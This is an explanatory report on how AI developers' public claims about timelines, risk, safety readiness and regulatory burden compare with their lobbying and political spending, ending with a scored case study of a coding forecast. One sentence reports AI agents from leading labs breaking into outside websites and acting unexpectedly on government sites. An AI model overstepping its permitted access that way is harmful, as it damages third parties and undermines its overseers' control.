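# AI companies' claims about capability and risk, and how they relate to the companies' lobbying

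## What the companies say, what they lobby for, and why the two are compared

AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and some others. They tell the public, investors and lawmakers how fast the technology will advance, how dangerous it is, whether their safeguards work and what regulation would cost. They also lobby on that regulation, directly and through groups they fund. Developers know their own unreleased systems better than outsiders do, so people who write or vote on AI laws need this information. But they also have reason to wonder how the lobbying affects what the companies tell them.

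By late September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that America's leading models were powerful enough to be dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. They made the case in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the two companies had to gain. Burke pointed to the coming midterm elections and to the money that the companies and their investors stood to make from stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies also seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

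Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven future threats than military AI, surveillance or hacking incidents that have already happened. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Sacks thinks the warnings are exaggerated, while Shoker thinks they draw attention away from more pressing dangers, which could be true even if the warnings are accurate.

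An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies are at least the right sort of evidence. A stock listing can't easily explain calls for regulation that began years earlier, and a pause in training sets a company back, though how much depends on how long it lasts.

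### Four kinds of claim

A claim, for present purposes, is a dated public statement by a company or its leaders on one of four subjects.

Timeline claims are about how soon AI will be able to do something. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI, roughly meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

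Risk claims are about what harm the technology could do and how likely that harm is, so they include reassurances as well as warnings. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that governments would have to step in "to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI, as O'Brien (2023) reported the same day in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. His statement combines a claim that the risks grow with the power of the systems and a vague request for government to act, and the two have to be separated before anyone can check either. O'Brien added that Altman and other executives welcomed some oversight but warned against rules they thought too heavy-handed, which gives a legislator little detail about the rules they would support.

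Claims about safety readiness concern whether a company's own precautions are good enough. Liz Bourgeois, the OpenAI spokesperson in Burke's story, said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves." About six weeks later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring they needed (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI has yet to present its side of the case.

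Another kind of claim concerns regulatory burden, meaning the expense, delay or lost innovation that a rule would cause. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), published on the day of the veto, reports that the tech industry called the bill, SB 1047, an "innovation killer." Such claims are hard to check when a bill never becomes law, because its effects on innovation can't be observed.

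### The laws the companies lobbied on

A lobbying position is what a company asked officials to do about a specific bill or rule, so being "for regulation" is too general to count as one in any useful sense. Five sets of particulars come up repeatedly.

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, developers would have had to make a full shutdown possible and adopt a written safety protocol. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing $500 million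 of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of where they were deployed, and that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 is a transparency law that requires developers to publish and report information but not to get approval before a release. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer over the same 10^26 threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. It must also summarize its assessments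 of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach but sets shorter deadlines. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New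 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Registration has opened, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general set up a team in November to enforce the law. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

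The European Union's AI Act is broader and has larger fines. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission that they are building one, and must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it poses. Most do this by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. The duties began in August 2025, and the power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. An amendment has postponed separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

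The last fight is over preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In November 2025, President Trump demanded a single federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). On December 11, he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which a safety group said did too little about advanced AI. In July, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's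 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As of December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state laws. If one passes, SB 53 contains a clause that yields to federal preemption.

SB 1047 would have barred any release that posed an unreasonable risk, a standard that developers did not set themselves. The later laws, SB 53 and RAISE, instead hold each large developer to the framework it wrote. This makes some claims about safety readiness enforceable for the first time, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The financial penalty is also small, since $1 million is under 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that SB 53 can fine. A company could therefore have fought SB 1047 and accepted SB 53 without changing its mind.

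The slogan "We support a national standard" needs the same care. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, describes a bill with independent audits for the largest developers. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors. A company that uses this slogan could back preemption because it wants those audits everywhere, or because it wants the state laws gone and expects little to replace them.

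### Four explanations and what each predicts

A company's claims and its lobbying might match or differ for at least four reasons, and people who argue about this often consider only one of them.

The first explanation is that companies exaggerate the danger, either for marketing or for regulatory capture. In the marketing version, saying that a product might endanger humanity makes it sound powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Regulatory capture is regulation bent to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In that version, a large developer frightens lawmakers into passing rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. If either version is right, alarming claims should turn out false more often than reassuring ones. The marketing version predicts that alarm will peak around fundraising and product launches, but implies little about which bills the company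 supports. The capture version predicts alarm around legislation, along with support for licenses and other fixed costs that weigh most on newcomers. The state laws discussed here are poorly suited to capture because their heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up escapes most of the burden.

The second, opposite story is that companies play down danger to avoid regulation. If so, their reassurances should get stronger as a binding rule, meaning one with a legal penalty, gets closer to passing. Their claims that safeguards are ready should turn out to be wrong more often than their warnings. Their forecasts of what a law would cost should be too high, and internal documents revealed by lawsuits or whistleblowers should show more concern than their press releases.

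Or companies might say what they believe and lobby accordingly, asking for rules if they think AI is dangerous and opposing them if they don't. Their claims should then stay about the same whether the audience is a senator, an investor or a customer, and should change when the evidence changes rather than when a bill reaches committee. Their errors should go in both directions. They should also sometimes back a rule that hurts them, which is hard to explain under either of the first two accounts. Sincere believers can still be badly wrong, and a company can attract staff who share its founders' errors.

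The fourth explanation, the least dramatic and probably too little discussed, is that nobody checks whether a company's claims and lobbying agree. The chief executive writes essays, the researchers publish evaluations, a policy team negotiates the text of bills, and a trade association that the company pays for sends its own letters. If this explanation is right, any mismatches should show no pattern. The company's claims should express more concern about risk than its lobbying in some cases and less in others. A mismatch that always favored the company would be evidence against this explanation and for one of the first two.

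These explanations overlap. A developer that warns of catastrophe and asks for rules fits the first and the third equally well. One that calls the risk remote and opposes a bill fits both the second and the third. Agreement between a company's words and its lobbying therefore does little to show which explanation is right. The evidence has to come from the timing, the direction of the errors and the positions that work against the company's interests.

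The stories can also be true at the same time. A company can exaggerate its models' capabilities to investors and the cost of a rule to legislators. It can also overstate both the danger of the technology and its own ability to handle it, because combining alarm with reassurance can be a good sales pitch. The four kinds of claim therefore need separate scores.

### Accuracy, sincerity and consistency

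Much of the public argument confuses three questions about a company's claim: whether it matches what happened (accuracy), whether the speaker believed it (sincerity), and whether it fits the company's other statements and its lobbying (consistency). Answering one does not answer the others.

The warnings of September 2026 plainly served companies that were preparing to sell shares. They also followed a run of incidents, listed in the same ABC News story, in which AI agents from leading labs had broken into outside websites and interacted with government sites in unexpected ways. Whatever the companies' motives, there was some evidence that these systems can do harm their makers did not intend. Sincere claims can also be false, for example when an engineer tells the public that a test environment is sealed, fully believing it, and is mistaken.

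A company can warn about AI and oppose an AI bill without contradicting itself, because it may object only to the bill's approach. Newsom took this position in his message vetoing SB 1047. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill addressed the problem. A company is inconsistent when its stated reason for opposing a bill conflicts with its stated view of the risk, for instance if it tells investors that dangerous capabilities are a year away and tells legislators that it is too early to regulate them.

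California and New York have written a version of these distinctions into law. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. This covers overstatement as well as understatement. Both laws exempt any statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so an attorney general has to show more than that the claim was false. But a sincere mistake about when a capability will arrive, or whether a safeguard will hold, does as much damage as a lie to the plans of a legislator who relied on it.

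## Collecting the record of claims and lobbying positions

The legal consequences of a false statement by an AI executive depend heavily on where it was made. A misleading sentence in a stock prospectus can cost the company a large sum in damages, while the same sentence on a podcast usually costs it nothing. A record of claims should therefore include where each one appeared, along with its date, exact wording and audience. It also helps to note which bills were pending that week, because that is tedious to reconstruct later.

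### What a falsehood costs, source by source

Testimony to Congress carries the most legal risk for a speaker who lies. Lying under oath is perjury, and the federal false-statements law can cover a knowing lie to a congressional inquiry even without an oath. Either crime carries up to five years in prison. But a prosecutor must prove that the witness knew a statement was false, and most of what executives tell Congress is forecast or opinion. Altman's remark to the Senate in May 2023 that governments would have to step in, for example, could hardly have been perjury. Hearings also leave out whatever members don't think to ask about. Committees often send witnesses written questions afterwards, and the answers can be more specific than anything said at the hearing.

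Company lawyers probably worry more about securities filings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the legal safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. But investors sue over risks that a company left out, and hardly ever over listed risks that never materialized, so lawyers list as many risks as they can.

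Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its stock offering, became public in October 2026. Its risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length is a poor measure of danger, though, since the section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400 words. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," a phrase highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot." He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal business.

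Both descriptions can be right, since a short warning is enough to protect a company from lawsuits and a long one might put off buyers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. This is a limit of the format, since a prospectus tends to leave out harms to outsiders that don't affect the company's finances. A reassurance in a filing deserves more weight than the warnings around it, because investors can sue over it.

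SB 53's ban on false or misleading claims has a smaller penalty, up to $1 million per violation, but is unusually broad. Its wording specifies what a statement must be about but not where it must be made, so a developer could apparently break the law in an interview as well as in its safety framework. The ban doesn't cover claims about timelines, jobs, the cost of regulation, or harms too small to meet the law's definition of catastrophic.

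From January 2027, New York will require large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). A new Connecticut law requires that a developer's officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of what its staff have anonymously reported about catastrophic risk. If a company's public statements are more optimistic than these records, a lawsuit could reveal the difference.

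In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California suspended its permit. In March 2025 a federal court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let key parts of an investor lawsuit proceed. The court also let investors challenge Cruise's claim of "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition, but not its claim of "fully driverless" cars, which it thought reasonable investors would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

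Pao and colleagues advise companies that want to avoid such suits to use plain, nontechnical language in public and to scrutinize words like "all" and "fully." If AI companies take this advice, as they presumably will, stricter penalties for false claims will also produce more claims too vague to prove false.

Responses to government consultations carry little legal risk. The false-statements law covers submissions to federal agencies in principle, but a policy argument seldom contains a factual claim that could support a prosecution. Letters about state bills also carry little risk. California forbids lobbyists to deceive officials about a material fact bearing on legislation, but a prediction that a bill will drive research abroad isn't yet a fact. Both kinds of document are valuable because they usually contain a definite request. They tend to omit what the company would settle for and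 any of its views on the risks that might help its opponents.

System cards are the reports that developers publish with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Until recently, a developer that published a misleading one risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, SB 53's ban on misleading statements has covered what system cards say about catastrophic risk, and under the RAISE Act a system card can serve as the transparency report due at release. The passages on catastrophic risk therefore now rank higher than the rest of the document. System cards have more technical detail than any other source here, but they tend to omit tests the company didn't run and models it uses in-house but hasn't released.

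Essays and interviews rank last by the penalty for a false statement. The speaker mostly risks their reputation, unless the subject is catastrophic risk or the company's shares are publicly traded. Once the shares trade, securities fraud law can apply to interviews too, though investors then have to show intent or recklessness. Executives speaking informally tend to drop conditions and exceptions and rarely name a bill, but they also make many of their boldest and most specific predictions. This ranking doesn't measure honesty, because an unguarded interview answer may be a better guide to what a chief executive thinks than a prospectus that lawyers have gone over line by line.

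### How to find out what a company asked for

Lobbying positions are harder to collect than claims because a company may prefer to keep them private. Organizations that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to report which side they took, so two companies that lobbied on opposite sides of a bill can file nearly identical forms.

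OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published that October. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. Their spending since the start of 2024 totals about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026.

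Nvidia sells chips and lobbies against limits on exporting them, while OpenAI and Anthropic have taken opposite sides on whether federal law should override state law. The companies' combined lobbying budget is therefore a measure of how much they have at stake in Washington, where members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, but not of which policies they support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the watchdog that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." That is an exaggeration, because some of Anthropic's political giving supports regulation.

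California is more helpful, because organizations there can register a position on a bill. On SB 1047, Google registered as "Oppose Unless Amended," Meta as having "Concerns," and Anthropic as "Support If Amended." These labels need careful reading because companies choose their own, and each label applies to only one version of the bill. Meta, for example, chose the mild label "Concerns" but also wrote a letter criticizing the bill's main requirements as too broad.

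A signed letter is better evidence because it gives reasons, though people can still read it differently. After California's legislature amended SB 1047, partly in response to Anthropic's objections, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs." He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found some aspects of it concerning. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, describes this position as cautious support, while others have called it neutral. It is safer to record Amodei's sentence along with any label.

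Companies can also oppose a bill through trade groups, without signing anything themselves. Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both represent Google and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act in 2025 and urged Hochul to veto it. The AI Alliance, which also includes Meta, did the same in a letter to state leaders. If a company keeps paying dues and doesn't object in public, it seems fair to count the association's letter as the company's position, marked as indirect, although a member can disagree with its association about a particular bill.

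### OpenAI and the EU AI Act in 2023

Sometimes a company's lobbying position becomes public only through documents it never meant to publish. In June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony, *TIME* reported on documents about OpenAI's dealings with EU officials, obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken parts of the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it argued that general models like GPT-4 shouldn't face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. It also pushed to delay transparency requirements and to limit liability for general-purpose models. Google and Meta also lobbied against strict duties for such models.

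OpenAI has a partial defense. The Act's "high-risk" category was designed for uses such as screening job applicants, and a company could sincerely think it fits general-purpose models badly while wanting different rules for much more powerful systems. The objections also weren't entirely secret, since Altman had told reporters that May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law. The requests about transparency and liability are harder to explain this way, because anyone who believes the risks are growing should want regulators to learn about them sooner.

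That spring, OpenAI both called for regulation and lobbied against it. The case is famous partly because the lobbying happened in Brussels. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so similar papers sent to congressional staff would stay private unless somebody leaked them. If more contradictions are known in Brussels than in Washington, that may just be because lobbying in Brussels is easier to check.

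### Positions on five measures

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of company positions is a useful starting point, but it needs checking against the letters it cites. For example, it lists licensing among Meta's objections to SB 1047, although the bill did not require a license. Several of its links also contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. The table below updates the comparison to December 2026. A dash means that the company has no known public position in its own name.

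| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support If Amended," then a letter leaning toward the final bill | Supported | Policy chief criticized the 2025 bill; company welcomed it at signing | Signed | Opposes it without adequate federal safeguards |
| OpenAI | Opposed, by letter | Opposed, by letter | Welcomed it at signing | Signed | Supports, in its Action Plan submission |
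| Google | "Oppose Unless Amended," with a letter | — | Opposed through trade groups | Signed | Supports, with a light federal framework |
| Meta | "Concerns," with a critical letter | After passage, called it a step in the right direction | Opposed through trade groups | Refused to sign | Supports, in its Action Plan submission |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its chief executive, endorsed it in a post | — | — | Signed only the safety and security chapter | — |

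Some of these entries are weaker evidence than others. Musk's post is an endorsement by the owner, with no company letter behind it. A company risks little by praising a bill that has already passed, as Meta did with SB 53 and Anthropic and OpenAI did with the RAISE Act. Signing the EU code isn't really lobbying, because the code is one way to meet duties that the Act imposes whether or not a company signs.

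The companies split most clearly in the preemption column, but even there their positions are conditional. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to a group that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Consistently with that statement, Anthropic could support a federal law that overrode the states if it judged the safeguards adequate. Google also pairs its support for preemption with a federal framework. The two companies might disagree mainly about what "adequate" means, which a yes-or-no table can't show.

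The best evidence for the column comes from March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for an AI Action Plan. The companies were answering the same request at about the same time, so differences between their submissions are unlikely to be due to the audience or that week's news. OpenAI asked for a national framework in place of differing state laws and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google wanted federal leadership on copyright, export controls and standards for AI development, and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Meta similarly complained about fragmented state laws.

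Anthropic's submission forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for government testing of models for national security risks, tighter export controls and better security at AI labs. The company with the most dramatic forecast also made the requests most concerned with risk, and to that extent its claims and lobbying were consistent. But like the other companies, it asked for little that would bind developers. Amodei publicly defended state laws that June, when Congress was considering a measure to override them.

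### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

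Leading the Future's committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of tech money, as it stood in early December. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

Public First's committees had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by October 22, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Known donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, and several other Anthropic employees, who together gave about $2.2 million. In June, Fortune (2026) cited a count in which the side that wanted more regulation had outspent the other, nearly $28 million to $22 million. That count covered "pro-safety" groups in general, so it isn't directly comparable to Citation Needed's total, which covers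 one network.

More than half of Public First's spending went to the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Stan puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, while the tracker lists $13.2 million. The lower figure is probably right for direct spending, because adding it to the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against him gives the $21.3 million total that Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in campaign finance records.

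All these figures leave out money that the groups don't have to disclose. Each network has an affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives that nonprofit's own total, which is more than six times what the tracker shows for its super PACs. The opposing network, Leading the Future, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a broader estimate of over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. The center campaigns against this kind of spending. Its figure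 measures money given, so it can't be added to the $79 million that super PACs spent.

Treating any of this as a company's lobbying position takes some judgment. The Brockmans gave the $25 million personally, and OpenAI doesn't appear among the donors under its own name. But a network funded by OpenAI's president spent $8.1 million to defeat an author of a law that OpenAI had welcomed six months earlier. A fair entry would list the spending under Brockman, with a cross-reference to OpenAI.

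Anthropic's $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action was a corporate gift, so it counts more directly. The company prohibited using the money for elections, but a nonprofit that has its public education work paid for can spend other donors' gifts on politics. Citation Needed lists Public First Action among the top donors to the Public First super PACs. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate super PACs.

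Ads funded by AI super PACs are little help in identifying lobbying positions; the donors and the networks' stated aims are better evidence. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," while another from the same network promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Viewers would learn nothing about AI policy from either ad.

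### How much evidence companies give regulators

Public comments on proposed federal rules are the only channel where researchers can compare companies' submissions with everyone else's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* for 40 federal dockets on AI, each a proposed rule or a request for information that later led to some government response. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after dropping those under two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns and extra attachments.

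They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract every source that a comment cited, whether in a hyperlink, a footnote or a reference list. Checked against 101 comments they had marked up by hand, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real citations or reports false ones. That is good enough for comparing groups, unless the model misses more citations in one group's comments than in another's. Finally, they sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, and estimated how many each type of commenter would cite in comments of the same length.

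Businesses cited less than every other kind of organization, though more than individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Businesses also relied heavily on websites, citing research articles 83 percent less often.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as earlier research had found for the food industry. Just 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis produced 55 percent of all self-citations, and only 10 of the 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 percent of those citations were to preprints, which had not been peer-reviewed, but this figure is based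 on only 117 citations.

These results bear on the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material that only they have the staff to produce. If companies were doing this through public comments, business submissions should contain the most citations, but they contain the fewest of any type of organization. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

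The study can't settle whether regulatory capture happens in other ways. It doesn't measure whether the comments influenced regulators, and companies also lobby through meetings, testimony and campaign money. "Business" means any firm that commented, so a hospital supplier counts the same as OpenAI. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses, so if a company relies on its association to cite sources, its own comments will make its lobbying look less well documented than it is.

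Tran and colleagues go further than their data when they suggest that industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a tactic for delay, because a count of citations can't reveal a motive. The count also can't measure a developer's most valuable evidence, which is its knowledge of its own unreleased models. If a regulator takes a developer's word because nobody else can examine the system, there may be no citation to count.

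## Turning a statement into a claim that can be scored

Company executives seldom phrase a forecast so that anyone can check it, and two careful people can read the same statement, look at the same facts and disagree about whether it came true. The usual remedy is to decide what would count as true before looking at what happened.

The scorer first records the exact words and the date, from a transcript or recording if there is one, and then writes down the event (what has to happen), the scope (where, or for whom) and the deadline. Speakers often leave one of these out. The scorer then has to supply it and should mark it as supplied, because any mistake in it is the scorer's.

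The record of a claim should keep its hedges and conditions. "Will," "I think," "may" and "could" express different amounts of confidence, so a summary that swaps one for another changes the claim. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company expected to slow down or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. If the others never do, the fair entry is "void," because Anthropic has neither kept nor broken its word.

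Next, the scorer chooses the evidence that will decide whether the claim was right, including the source and the unit of measurement, before looking at the outcome. The scorer cannot follow this order for an old claim whose outcome everybody already knows. The next best thing is to score the claim under every reasonable reading and show all the verdicts.

### "Writing 90 percent of the code"

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, contains several claims that need separate entries, including one that the company's safety commitments had held up well. The best-known claim came in an answer about jobs. Amodei said a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in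 three to six months." He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. A programmer, he said, would still have to specify what the software should do, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

These are two predictions with different hedges. Business Insider's report that week opened with the weaker one, that AI "could be writing all of the code in our software in a year."

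The 90 percent prediction had a fairly clear deadline of September 10, 2025, if we allow the full six months of his range. The scope is much less clear, because Amodei never said whose code he meant. He was answering a question about employment in general, so the natural reading is all professional programming, but the phrase "what we are finding" in the same sentence suggests he had Anthropic's own experience in mind. He also didn't say what the 90 percent was a share of. It could be everything AI drafts, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes, or only the lines that engineers merge into the shared code that a company's products run on.

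If he meant all code, he was wrong by a wide margin. In early September 2025, a column in The Information, *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to assess the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. The column appears to have come out a few days before the six months ended, and a chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence. But better figures also suggest he was wrong about all code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the company's share at about 30 percent in April 2025. It also cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub.

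In October 2025, Amodei defended a narrower reading of the prediction. He told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that some people thought it was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was "on many teams," but "not uniformly."

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disagreed. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, it estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged code across the company, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. The share would be closer to 90 percent than to 50 if it included all code that was at all useful, but that is hard to measure, and Redwood doubted that most listeners understood the claim that way. Its estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff,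 so outsiders can't check them. Still, Amodei himself had said in September that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and a range that starts at 70 is hard to reconcile with calling the 90 percent figure "absolutely true."

The company's figures kept rising in 2026. In January Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool Claude Code, put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%," while a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70 and 90 percent. The June report gave a more careful figure of more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. A footnote explained that the public estimates of 90 percent or more by Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code. In November the company amended the registration statement for its stock offering. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new version put Claude's share of code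 contributions in September at over 90 percent.

| What "the code" means | At the deadline, September 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All professional code | Clear miss | Unsettled |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Miss; about 50 percent a month later, by Redwood Research's estimate | Over 80 percent in May 2026, over 90 percent by September 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Too close to call | 90 percent or more by mid-2026, by its leaders' estimates |
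| Code on some Anthropic teams | Probably a hit | Hit |

The fairest single reading of the prediction is probably that it refers to merged code at Anthropic, because this gives Amodei the benefit of the doubt on scope and uses the ordinary meaning of "writing code." On that reading the prediction was wrong, since Anthropic reached 90 percent most of a year after the deadline. Redwood guessed in October 2025 that reaching it would take 9 to 15 months from the original forecast, which also looks slightly too early.

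Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits. It rose to half in about eight months, which was unusually fast and which few people predicted, and this makes Amodei's forecast look better. But the low starting point also makes the forecast look worse, because he said "we are not far" from 90 percent only weeks after the share had been close to zero.

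### Putting a number on the miss

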